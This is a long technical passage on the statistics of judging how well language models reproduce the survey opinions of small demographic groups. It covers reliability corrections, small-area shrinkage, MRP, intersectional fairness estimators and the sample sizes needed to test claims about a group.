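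Correlations corrected for measurement noise can be very unstable when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. No true correlation can exceed 1, so some researchers cap corrected values at 1, as *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* does. Capping makes a failed correction look like a perfect correlation, so papers should report how many values they capped.

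Leaving out cases where the correction fails can also make a model look better. Eriksson and colleagues had to drop three of the 150 scenarios for GPT-5, and one each for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because the model's answers had no measurable reliability. This can happen when a model rates a scenario almost identically in every society and so fails to reproduce the pattern. Dropping so few scenarios hardly matters here, but exclusions could matter in a study with many small cells.

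Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows that correlated errors can raise a correlation instead of lowering it. This could happen if a developer trains and tests a model on answers from the same people, because the model can learn that sample's quirks. Dividing by the reliability then inflates a correlation that was already too high. It would be safer to train the model on one half of the respondents and test it on the other.

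Comparing split halves also cannot reveal a bias that both halves share. On average, 70% of the respondents in each society were students, and a random split puts students in both halves. Eriksson and colleagues checked whether the large share of students mattered. The student averages were almost identical to the full-sample averages, but students made up most of the full sample. Asking GPT-5 about students specifically also made little difference.

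### Predicted experiments

Correlations can be much higher when the effects are well measured. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative US samples. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 measured ones. The journal version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that accuracy stayed high for studies not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended.

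Measured effects contain sampling error too, so 0.85 understates how well GPT-4 predicted the true ones. The corrected correlation would be 0.90 if 90% of the variation between measured effects were real, and 0.95 if 80% were. But this correction doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, and even a model that doubled every effect would have a correlation of 1.

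The results were much weaker for differences between demographic groups. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the 2024 study found low correlations for interactions with characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. Noise could explain much of this. Suppose the overall effects have a reliability of 0.9, while the interactions are half as large and have twice the standard error, as in the earlier sample-size example. Their true variance is then a quarter as large and their sampling variance four times as large, so their reliability falls to 0.36. Even a perfect model would then have a correlation of only 0.6, and a model as good as GPT-4 was on the overall effects would have one of about 0.54. Unless the reliability is also reported, a low correlation for group differences is therefore weak evidence that a model misrepresents the groups.

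### Dividing by people's own consistency

Researchers who simulate individuals have a related problem, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model matched about 69% of their General Social Survey answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues divided the model's match rate for each person by that person's own match rate, which gave an average score of 0.85.

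A model can score above 1 on this scale. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to yes/no questions 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers to the same question agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer is right 90% of the time, so it scores 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. The model scores above 1 because the person's second answer is a noisy prediction of the first, much as one half of a survey sample is a noisy benchmark for the other.

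The choice of benchmark can also change which group seems better represented. This invented example extends the calculation to two groups:

| | More consistent group | Less consistent group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's accuracy | 70% | 62% |
| People's agreement with their own earlier answers | 82% | 70% |
| Accuracy divided by that agreement | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Highest accuracy any model could reach | 90% | 82% |
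| Accuracy divided by that maximum | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Dividing raw accuracy by retest consistency puts the less consistent group ahead, while dividing it by the highest possible accuracy puts that group slightly behind. This maximum is harder to estimate, because people may remember their first answers and some questions produce more inconsistency than others. A paper that compares groups should therefore report raw accuracy and retest consistency as well as the ratio.

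Retesting also does not measure sampling error. If a group has only 20 respondents, asking the same 20 people again shows how stable their answers are, but not how well they represent the rest of the group.

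## Borrowing information from other groups

Twenty respondents alone reveal little about their group, but the same poll includes thousands of other people, many of whom share some of the group's attributes. Small-area estimation methods use these people's answers to help estimate results for groups with few respondents. Statisticians mostly apply these methods to places, such as counties where a national survey reached only a few households, but the same mathematics applies to demographic groups.

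The usual alternative to borrowing information is to publish no estimate for a small group. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests schoolchildren across the US, reports no average for a subgroup with fewer than 62 students. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) argues that this keeps small groups out of policy discussions about disparities, and proposes borrowing information instead.

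### The Fay-Herriot model

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the standard model in 1979. As *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025) recounts, they wanted to estimate income per person in small places and used housing data and tax records to supplement the survey. The model has two equations:

direct estimate = true value + sampling error

true value = prediction + group effect

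The prediction comes from a regression on covariates, which are facts the researcher knows about every group. For Black women over 65, these could be race, sex and age, and the prediction would add up the separate effects of the three. The group effect is the difference between the group's true value and this prediction. It has mean zero across groups and variance A. The sampling error has variance D, which is p(1 − p)/n for a simple random sample.

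The direct estimate is therefore off by the sampling error, and the prediction is off by the group effect. If a researcher averages the two and gives the direct estimate a weight of w, the expected squared error is

w²D + (1 − w)²A

which is smallest when

w = A / (A + D)

Moving a noisy result towards a prediction in this way is called shrinkage. Without covariates, the prediction is the average of all the groups, and w is the reliability of the group's result, as defined for correlations.

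Suppose A is 0.0025, so groups typically differ from their predictions by 5 percentage points. In the table, 70% of a group's respondents agree with a statement, and the prediction for the group is 55%. The sampling variances are calculated as if half the respondents agreed.

| Respondents | Weight on the group's own result | Shrunken estimate | Typical error of the direct estimate | Typical error of the shrunken estimate |
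| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 17% | 57.5% | 11.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 33% | 60% | 7.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 67% | 65% | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 91% | 68.6% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

Now suppose a language model answers 57% for the group of 50. That answer is 13 points from the direct estimate but only 3 points from the shrunken one. The model's answer and the survey responses are the same in both comparisons, so the 10-point difference comes from the researcher's assumption about how far a group's opinion is likely to be from what its attributes predict.

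### Where the weight comes from

Researchers have to estimate A from the data. They can take the variance of the gaps between direct estimates and predictions, then subtract the average sampling variance, as in Cochran's correction for the spread of scores. With few groups, the result can be zero even when real group effects exist. Every weight is then zero, and each group's estimate equals its prediction regardless of how its members answered. A fully Bayesian analysis avoids this by averaging over a range of plausible values of A.

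The sampling variance is also an estimate, and *On improving the estimates of the sampling variances via Global-Local priors* (2026) points out that errors in it carry over into the weights. The worst case is a cell of, say, 15 people who all give the same answer. The usual formula then gives a sampling variance of zero, so the weight is 1 and the least reliable result in the survey is left unadjusted. In an example in *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025), the variance was missing, zero or close to zero for 12 of 300 districts. The paper's remedy was to add an invented cluster of respondents to each of those 12 districts, with the average result of the surrounding region. A more common remedy is to use data from all the groups to fit a curve that predicts the variance from facts such as sample size.

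*Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that survey weights enter the model through the direct estimate and its standard error. With the design effect of 2.8 found for Muslims in Pew's May survey, the direct estimate for a cell of 50 would count for 15% of the final estimate instead of 33%, so a researcher who ignored the design effect would shrink too little. The same paper describes converting shares to another scale, such as log odds, before shrinking them and then converting them back, which keeps estimates between 0% and 100%.

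The Fay-Herriot weight depends on a group's sampling variance but not on how unusual its result is, so a group with truly distinctive opinions is pulled toward its prediction as strongly as any other group with the same sampling variance. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* instead adapts the amount of borrowing to the data, and tests this on 234 groups of students ranging in size from 2 to over 30,000. However, no method can do much to fix this problem in the smallest groups. In the example with 50 respondents, the typical difference between direct estimates and predictions is 8.7 points, so a 15-point gap is not rare enough to show that the group's opinions are distinctive.

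### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Political scientists often use a related method, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which starts from individual respondents rather than group results. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) explains that MRP combines small-area estimation, which reduces variance, with poststratification, which corrects for a sample that doesn't resemble the population.

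The researcher first fits a model to everyone in the survey, such as

probability of agreeing = logit⁻¹(intercept + race effect + sex effect + age effect + education effect)

where logit⁻¹ converts log odds into a probability. The model treats the education effects, for example, as draws from a normal distribution around zero and estimates the variance of that distribution from the answers. This pulls the effects of categories with few respondents towards zero. If the groups of interest are US states, the model also has an effect for each state, centred on a prediction from facts about the state such as its last presidential vote.

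The fitted model then gives a predicted share for every type of person, including types the survey never reached. Finally, the researcher averages these predictions using the number of people of each type in the population, usually from census data:

group estimate = Σ Nᵣπᵣ / Σ Nᵣ

Here πᵣ is the predicted share for type r and Nᵣ is the number of such people in the group. Suppose the model predicts that 65% of older Black women without a degree and 45% of those with a degree agree with a statement. If 23% of the group have a degree, the estimate is 60%. If 40% of the respondents have a degree, averaging the same predictions over the sample would give 57%.

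The model above can't represent an interaction. However many Black women answer the survey, it still predicts their log odds by adding the separate effects. *Deep Interactions with MRP* (Ghitza and Gelman, 2013) adds effects for combinations of attributes to capture interactions. It estimates turnout and vote choice in the 2004 and 2008 US presidential elections for groups defined by several demographic and geographic characteristics. Each added effect shrinks towards zero unless the data support it, so the model can detect a strong interaction in a large cell but will mostly miss one in a cell of 20 respondents.

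Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* notes that MRP needs a separate model for every outcome. OpinionQA would therefore need at least 1,498 models. MRP also needs population counts for every type of person, and the US census can't supply them for Mormons or Muslims because it does not ask about religion.

### How accurate MRP is

Two early studies found that MRP worked well in samples too small for ordinary state averages. Lax and Phillips tested it on two questions in 2009, and Warshaw and Rodden on six in 2012. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, ran a much larger test with 89 policy questions. At least 25,000 people in large US surveys had answered each question, and the study treated those people as the population. For each question, Buttice and Highton drew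 1,500 people at random, estimated opinion in every state with MRP, and compared the estimates with the full data. They repeated this 200 times.

The average correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across the 89 questions, with a median of 0.56. MRP was usually still more accurate than the raw state averages, but those are easy to improve on, because about half the states would have fewer than 20 respondents in a sample of 1,500. MRP did best on 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, which resemble the questions it had done well on in the early tests.

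| | 13 cultural questions | Other 76 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlation with true state opinion | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Average error, as a share of the true standard deviation between states | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Variation between states that the state-level predictors explain | 63% | 31% |
| Share of all variation in opinion that lies between states | 2.4% | 0.9% |

The last two rows largely explain the first two. MRP works well if the state-level predictors are good and the states really differ. It made little difference how well age, sex, race and education predicted individual answers.

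These results probably understate MRP's accuracy somewhat, because the "true" state opinions are also noisy. In a survey of 30,000, a state as small as Vermont has only about 95 respondents. Still, a language model that exactly matched the full-data opinion of every state would have a correlation of only about 0.56 with these MRP estimates on the median question. Demographic groups may be easier to estimate than states, since parties and religions often differ more than states do, but this will vary by question.

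Lax, Phillips and Ghitza responded to the study in *Mister P* (2013), a post on Gelman's blog. Gelman (2013) then published a reply from Buttice and Highton, who stressed that a researcher with a single national sample can hardly tell whether the MRP estimates are good or bad. This difficulty is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to use MRP estimates as a reference for language models.

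Later tests have not settled the matter. FORRT's *Deep Interactions with MRP*, an entry in a replication database, lists one replication of Ghitza and Gelman's work and records its outcome as mixed. The 2017 replication found the same general pattern of income and voting as earlier work but different results in particular states. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* compared estimates from MRP and a new weighting method with actual turnout in congressional districts. When the new method was wrong, it was wrong in the same way as MRP, so agreement between two methods that borrow information is weak evidence that either is right.

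### Why a shrunken reference can favour the wrong model

A shrunken estimate is usually a better guide to what a small group thinks than a direct one. It can still be a worse standard for comparing language models, because it moves the reference towards the opinion predicted from demographics, and a model that treats people as the sum of their categories gives much the same prediction.

In the invented example, 80% of Black women agree with a statement, but adding the effects of race and sex predicts 70%. If the group's own responses get a weight of one third, the shrunken estimate would average about 73%. Against that estimate, a model that correctly answers 80% would look seven points off, while one that answers 70% would look only three points off.

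The problem also affects groups without large interactions. The next table compares two models over many groups of 50 people, again with a standard deviation of 5 points for the group effects. One model gives the exact population share for every group, and the other gives only the demographic prediction. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

| Reference | Exact model | Prediction-only model |
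| --- | --- | --- |
| True population shares | 0 | 4.0 |
| Direct estimates | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Shrunken estimates | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The direct estimates make both models look less accurate than they are but rank them correctly. The shrunken estimates reverse the ranking. In this example, the reversal happens whenever a group has fewer than 100 respondents, because the prediction then has more weight than the group's own answers. With 1,000 respondents, the exact model has the lower measured error, at 1.2 points against 3.8.

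Shrinkage favors models that get the broad categories right but miss whatever is particular to a combination of them, which is the failure an intersectional evaluation is supposed to detect. It gives no such advantage to models that exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, as many do, because their answers are also far from the predictions.

Shrunken estimates also vary too little from group to group, as the statistician Thomas Louis showed in 1984. Suppose there are no covariates, so the estimate for each group of 50 moves towards the overall average. The true shares have a standard deviation of 5 points, the direct estimates 8.7 and the shrunken estimates 2.9. A model that matched the true shares exactly would seem to show only 58% of the real differences between groups when compared with the direct estimates, and to exaggerate them by 73% when compared with the shrunken ones.

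One solution is to shrink less. If each group keeps √w (58%) of its distance from the average instead of w (33%), the estimates have the correct spread, and their typical error rises only from 4.1 points to 4.6. But Shen and Louis showed in 1998 that no single set of estimates can be best for individual values, ranks and overall spread at once, so a researcher has to choose estimates that suit the score.

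Shrinkage doesn't strengthen weakened correlations either. If all the groups are the same size, their estimates all move the same proportion of the way towards a common average, so their correlation with a model's answers doesn't change. Adding covariates can raise the correlation, but it does so most for models that rely on the same covariates.

### Language models as predictors

A researcher might be tempted to use a language model's answers as the prediction, since they are available for every group and every question. If the researcher then scores the same model against the result, the test is circular. The reference is w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × model's answer, so the measured error is

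w × |direct estimate − model's answer|

A weight of one third would make a 30-point error look like a 10-point error. The smaller the group, the better the model would appear to represent it.

A regression that uses the model's answers as a covariate is less crude. It would give no weight to answers that had no relation to the survey, and it would correct an error that was the same for every group. But it would not correct an error in one small group, because that group has too few respondents to reveal it. Using a different language model as the predictor helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

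A language model can be a legitimate predictor when the study is not judging that model. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, had GPT-5-nano predict how satisfied people were with chatbot conversations, to estimate average satisfaction from fewer human ratings. Its predictions correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the average ratings for 63 categories of conversation. Using GPT-5-nano did not make the test circular, because the study was estimating human satisfaction rather than judging GPT-5-nano.

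### Using borrowed estimates safely

The shrunken estimate is the centre of a range of plausible values, which Bayesian statisticians call the posterior distribution. In the example with 50 respondents, it is roughly a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. A model that answers 57% could therefore be anywhere from 5 points too high to 11 points too low, which is much more informative than "3 points off". To include this uncertainty in a fidelity score, the researcher draws many values from the posterior, scores the model against each one, and reports the average and spread of the scores.

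Scoring models against posterior draws can still favour the wrong one. In the comparison above, the prediction-only model would be an average of 4.0 points from the draws, which equals its true error. The exact model would be an average of 4.6 points away, although its true error is zero. The posterior contains only information from the survey and the covariates, so scoring against it does not reward a model for having more information.

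Direct estimates are better for an average over many groups. Subtracting the sampling variance from the squared distances to the direct estimates would, on average, give the correct scores of 0 for the exact model and 25 squared points for the prediction-only model. Borrowing is more useful for a statement about a single group, where a noise-corrected direct result would be too uncertain to interpret.

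Researchers should also check that the borrowing works. They can take a large group, keep only 50 of its respondents, and see how close the shrunken estimate comes to the group's full result. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) examines another method, data thinning. In the simplest version, the researcher adds random noise to one copy of a direct estimate and subtracts the same noise from another. If the noise has the same variance as the sampling error, the two copies have independent errors. The researcher can then fit the model to one copy and test it on the other, without anyone's individual answers.

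The held-out data contain sampling error too, so a simple test makes every method look worse than it is. Kawano and colleagues derived a correction and tried it on conversation data in which they knew all 68,371 ratings. The uncorrected tests put the chosen method's error at several times its true value, while the corrected score came close to the true error. In one sample of 6,837 ratings, the corrected score also ranked seven candidate methods in the right order.

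A check on average error can still miss a failure in one unusual group. Papers should therefore report both direct and shrunken results, along with the prediction and weight used for shrinkage. If a model looks good for older Black women only after shrinkage, readers can then see that the result depends mostly on other groups' answers.

### Borrowing for performance scores

Researchers can also shrink the faithfulness scores themselves, pulling each group's score toward those of other groups. Fairness researchers have done this for years with classifiers' accuracy scores, which are as noisy for a small group as survey shares are.

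In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used hospital records of diabetes patients to train a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They evaluated it on samples of 5,000 patients, divided into 32 groups by combination of race, age and sex. A typical sample contained 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

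Their method fits a regression to the 32 group scores. The regression has an indicator for each race, age band and sex, one for each of the 32 combinations, and seven medical variables. It minimises

Σ (1/σₐ²)(predicted score − observed score)² + λ Σ |coefficients|

where σₐ² is the sampling variance of group a's score. The second sum is a penalty known as the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. If λ is zero, the regression reproduces the observed scores exactly, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same score. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by testing on held-out data.

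The estimates were checked against results from all 73,988 hospital admissions that had been set aside. The regression was substantially more accurate than separate scores for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two older shrinkage formulas did about as well, but the regression also provides confidence intervals. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

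A second test, on speech recognition data, shows how easily a false interaction can appear. The data had 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. Treating the clips as independent gave strong evidence that race and gender interact in the systems' error rates. After Herlihy and colleagues averaged the results for each speaker, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain them. They say interactions could still exist and caution that two datasets are not enough to show that the method works everywhere.

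Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, estimate one overall measure of unfairness instead of a score for each group. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest group's chances of an outcome. It is very sensitive to small groups and can be infinite if nobody in a group has the outcome. Their preferred model is a logistic regression on the separate attributes that lets an intersectional group's estimate depart from the regression's prediction if the group has enough data to justify it. It works much like the Fay-Herriot model, but on individual yes/no outcomes.

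To test it, they estimated the measure from 1% of two datasets and compared the results with estimates from the full data. The table gives average errors.

| Method | Census income data | Criminal justice data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw group shares | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Group shares with simple smoothing | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| The same with group effects | 0.34 | 0.39 |
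| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

On the census data, an error of 2.11 means that the ratio between groups is off by a factor of about eight, compared with 1.4 for an error of 0.34. The method without group effects did better on the criminal justice data, and the neural network did worse than the raw shares on both datasets. Foulds and colleagues had no independent ground truth, so they measured error against the median full-data estimate across all their methods.

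Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, object that the Foulds model needs careful tuning and a lot of computation. They offer simple smoothing as one alternative, estimating a group's share as (k + α)/(n + α + β) when k of its n members have the outcome. This also needs tuning. With α and β both set to 1, a group of five with no high earners gets an estimate of 14%. These values pull every group's estimate towards 50%, regardless of the other groups' results. *MESD* (2026), a measure of how stable a model's explanations are for different groups, does use information from other groups. It gives a group's own result a weight of n/(n + λ), where the researcher sets λ. In the Fay-Herriot example, the equivalent λ would be 100. A researcher who sets λ by hand is therefore in effect guessing how much the groups differ.

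Newer methods also borrow from outside the dataset. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) consider a company that buys an AI model and evaluates it on its own small dataset, using summary results from other customers to help. In one test, 50 US states and territories stood in for the customers, and the groups were combinations of race, sex and age. Borrowing halved the error of the group scores in a typical state and increased it in two. Most of the benefit came from the overall average and the separate attributes, and adding effects for pairs of attributes did not help. This fits the evidence that opinions, too, are roughly additive, but the comparison left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data.

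They also warn that shrinkage biases results towards less disparity, which could make a model look fairer than it is. The raw spread of scores has the opposite bias and makes disparities look too large. An evaluation that reports shrunken scores needs intervals to show how large the remaining disparities could be.

Most of the gain from borrowing information across groups comes from good predictors rather than from pooling itself. Kawano and colleagues estimated how accurately phi-4, a Microsoft language model, performs 34 types of task, using about 27 questions per type. Direct estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking them towards the overall average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points after they added how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and grouped related tasks together. A researcher who has only a group's demographic labels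 should therefore expect a smaller improvement.

All these methods assume that the raw score is right on average. Accuracy meets this assumption, but distance from a survey does not, because it includes the noise floor. When scores are averaged over many questions, shrinkage, like Cochran's correction, would leave almost all of the false difference between small and large groups in place. The noise floor therefore must be removed from the scores before shrinkage is applied.

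## Which claims about a group can be tested

A poll with 50 members of a group is usually too small to show that a model is wrong about them on one question, but it can be large enough to show that the model is wrong on average over hundreds of questions. Papers often describe both findings as "the model misrepresents this group", although the two claims need different tests and very different amounts of data.

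The table lists six claims that researchers make about a group G. The last column shows how many respondents are needed for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of establishing the claim when it is true. The numbers assume a 5% significance level, an evenly split group and an exact model answer. They are effective sample sizes, so a weighted survey needs more respondents.

| Claim about the model | What the survey has to show | Effective respondents in G |
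| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong about G on one question | The group's share differs from the model's answer | 196 for a 10-point error, 784 for a 5-point error |
| Wrong about G on average | The squared errors exceed the sampling variance | About 50 for a typical error of 5 points over 500 questions |
| Worse for G than for H | The model's error is larger in G | 392, and as many in H, for a 10-point difference |
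| Better for G than another model | The group's share is closer to this model's answer | 39 if the two models are 20 and 25 points too high |
| Faithful to G | The error is smaller than a chosen limit | About 860 for a limit of 5 points |
| Unfaithful to some group out of 60 | A group's error stands out after allowing for 60 tests | About 440 for a 10-point error |

### Errors on one question and over many

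To test a single answer, a researcher divides the gap between the model and the survey by the survey's standard error. The result is significant if it exceeds 1.96. As with interactions, 80% power requires a true error of 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.5/√n and a true error of d, this gives

n = (2.8 × 0.5 / d)² = (1.4 / d)²

Few small groups reach the 196 respondents needed to reliably detect a 10-point error. Pew's May 2026 survey oversampled Muslims, but their effective sample size was still about 185. A national sample of 5,000 would be expected to include 57 Black women over 65, enough to reliably detect only errors of about 19 points or more, even before weighting. The required number of respondents doubles if the researcher samples one model answer per human respondent instead of reading the model's exact probabilities.

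Testing a model's average error over many questions takes fewer respondents than testing its error on a single question. The researcher squares each error, subtracts the estimated sampling variance, and tests whether the average is above zero. With 50 respondents and 500 questions whose answers correlate at 0.1, this test has 80% power to detect a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 5 points. A consistent lean in one direction, such as a model that is always too liberal, needs to be about 6 points to be detected. Neither test can identify which of the 500 answers are wrong.

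*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* is an early attempt to replace raw distances with tests. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer 498 contentious OpinionQA questions as a member of various demographic groups. For each group and question, they pooled the human and model answers, then repeatedly shuffled the "human" and "model" labels. If the difference under the real labels was larger than in 95% of the shuffles, they rejected the hypothesis that both sets of answers came from the same distribution.

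For every group, the paper reports rejections on at least 75% of the 498 questions. A perfect model would fail about 5% of these tests, or 25, but GPT-3.5-Turbo failed at least 373. The test treats answers as independent draws from one distribution, which ignores survey weights. Even with a design effect of 2, though, a perfect model would fail only about 17% of the tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old, was clearly wrong about all of these groups on average.

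The share of rejected questions is a poor way to rank groups, however, because it depends on sample size. If a model is ten points off on every question, the test will reject it on about 29% of questions for a group of 50 respondents, 81% for a group of 200 and nearly all for a group of 1,000. Rejection rates therefore tend to make small groups look better represented, while distance scores tend to make them look worse. The paper notes that people over 65 had relatively high rejection rates, but they are one of the larger groups in Pew's polls, so their high rate is partly due to sample size.

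The study also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two sets of cumulative shares. With 50 human answers and 50 model answers, the test's standard formula requires a gap of at least 27 percentage points to be statistically significant.

### Comparing two groups

When researchers compare a model's errors in two groups, G and H, the sampling errors of both groups affect the result. If the groups are the same size, this doubles the variance, so detecting a 10-point difference takes 392 effective respondents in each group instead of the 196 needed to test one group alone. If H is much larger than G, G needs only a few more than 196. For example, about 217 are enough when H has 2,000 effective respondents.

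The difference between two signed errors shows how wrong the model is about the gap between the groups, but it does not always show which group the model represents worse. If a model's figure is ten points too high for women and ten points too low for men, the model gets the gender gap wrong by 20 points but is equally wrong about both groups. When errors go in opposite directions, a researcher can compare their sizes by adding the signed errors instead of subtracting them, and the sum is as noisy as the difference. This works only if the direction of each error is clear. Over many questions, it is easier to compare average squared errors after removing each group's sampling variance.

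The choice of questions is another source of uncertainty. Redrawing respondents shows only how the result might change with different people. A study with 16 questions can establish that a model was worse for one group on those questions, but not whether it would also be worse on others.

### Why comparing two models is easier

Two models tested on the same group face the same sampling error, and in squared distances it cancels. Let a and b be the models' answers, p the group's true share and p̂ the survey's estimate. Then

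(a − p̂)² − (b − p̂)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)p̂

Sampling noise inflates a squared distance through the term p̂², whose average is p² + p(1 − p)/n. Both distances contain that term, so it disappears from the difference. What remains contains p̂ only to the first power, and since p̂ equals p on average,

average difference = a² − b² − 2(a − b)p = (a − p)² − (b − p)²

which is the true difference in squared error. No noise floor has to be estimated or subtracted, however small the group is. For questions with several options, the same argument applies to each option in turn. It also works for Kullback–Leibler divergence with the survey shares first, where the difference between two models is Σ p̂ᵢ ln(bᵢ/aᵢ).

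Sampling error still makes the difference vary from poll to poll. But the right-hand side of the first equation equals (a − b)(a + b − 2p̂), so its sign depends only on whether p̂ is above or below (a + b)/2, the midpoint between the two models' answers. To tell which model is closer, a researcher only has to show which side of the midpoint the group's true share is on.

Suppose 45% of 50 respondents agree with a statement, and model A estimates 40% while model B estimates 80%. A is closer to the truth if the group's true share is below 60%, the midpoint of the two estimates. The survey result is 15 points below that midpoint, or 2.1 standard errors, which is significant evidence that A is better for this group. The survey gives much less information about how wrong A is, because the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 31% to 59%. A's estimate could be 9 points too high or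 19 points too low.

The gain is greatest when both models err in the same direction. If one model's estimate is 20 points too high and the other's is 25 points too high, the midpoint between them is 22.5 points from the truth, and 39 respondents are enough to show which model is better. Detecting the same 5-point difference between two separate groups would take 1,568 respondents in each. The comparison is harder if one model is right and the other is ten points off, because the midpoint is then only 5 points from the truth and the test needs 784 respondents.

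When two models are compared using absolute gaps or Wasserstein distances, the survey noise cancels only partly. The better model still comes out ahead on average, but by less. In an evenly split group of 50 respondents, a perfect model's average lead over one with a 5-point error shrinks from 5 points to 1.4.

Sampling error cancels in a comparison of two models only if both are scored against the same respondents. It doesn't cancel on a leaderboard that takes one model's score from a 2023 poll and another's from a 2026 poll. Bias from misclassified respondents or nonresponse doesn't cancel even when the respondents are the same. The reference also has to be the group's direct estimate, since a shrunken estimate can favour the wrong model.

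### Showing that a model is faithful

Finding no significant gap between a model and a small group is very weak evidence that the model represents the group well, though researchers sometimes draw that conclusion. The smaller the survey, the more likely a significance test is to miss a real error. With 50 respondents, an ordinary test misses a ten-point error in about 70% of polls. With 20 respondents, it misses even a 15-point error in 73%.

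An equivalence test assumes that the model's error is too large unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest error that would not matter for the intended use, then runs two tests, one to reject an overestimate larger than the margin and one to reject an underestimate larger than the margin. Testing each at the 5% level amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the error lies inside the margin.

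Showing with 80% power that a model's error is within a margin of 5 points takes about 860 effective respondents if the model is perfect, and about 1,700 if it is 2 points off. With a margin of 10 points, 214 are enough for a perfect model.

No model can pass, either, if the survey has too few respondents from the group. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, so for an evenly split group with fewer than 271 effective respondents, it is wider than ±5 points even if the model matches the survey exactly. For ±10 points, the minimum is 68. A survey with 50 members of such a group therefore can't show that any model is within ten points of them on a single question.

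Averaging over many questions makes fidelity easier to establish, but it can hide serious failures. A model with a root-mean-square error of 5 points over 500 questions might be about 5 points off everywhere, or it might be 25 points off on 20 questions and exactly right on the other 480. Those 20 could be the ones that matter most to the group.

Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, since they could otherwise always find one wide enough for a favoured model to pass. The margin should also allow for errors that a confidence interval doesn't include. If nonresponse could plausibly shift a group's result by 3 points, a model shown to be within 5 points of the survey might be 8 points from the group's true value.

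### Searching many groups for a failure

Suppose a researcher tests a perfect model against 60 groups on one question. At the 5% level, about three groups will show a significant error by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 95%. (OpinionQA's 60 groups overlap, because each respondent belongs to about a dozen of them, so for that dataset the figure is only approximate.)

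The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 groups, each p-value has to be below 0.0008, and the sample needed to detect a 10-point error rises from 196 to about 440. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but errors for small groups will almost never reach significance.

False-discovery control accepts a few false alarms as long as they are a small share of the groups flagged. In the usual procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k groups. Suppose ten groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03 and five above 0.2. Ordinary tests flag five groups, Bonferroni flags two, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags four.

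If the claim is only that a model fails some group, without saying which, a researcher can measure each group's gap in standard errors, square it and add up the results. Suppose a model is 5 points off for each of 60 separate groups of 50 people. A test of any single group would detect the error only 11% of the time, but the combined test would detect that something is wrong about three quarters of the time.

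Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, for classifiers that make yes/no decisions. They measure the difference between the share of a group that gets a favourable decision and the share of everyone else who gets one. Auditors often call a classifier unfair when this difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 20 points, whether the group has 10 members or 10,000.

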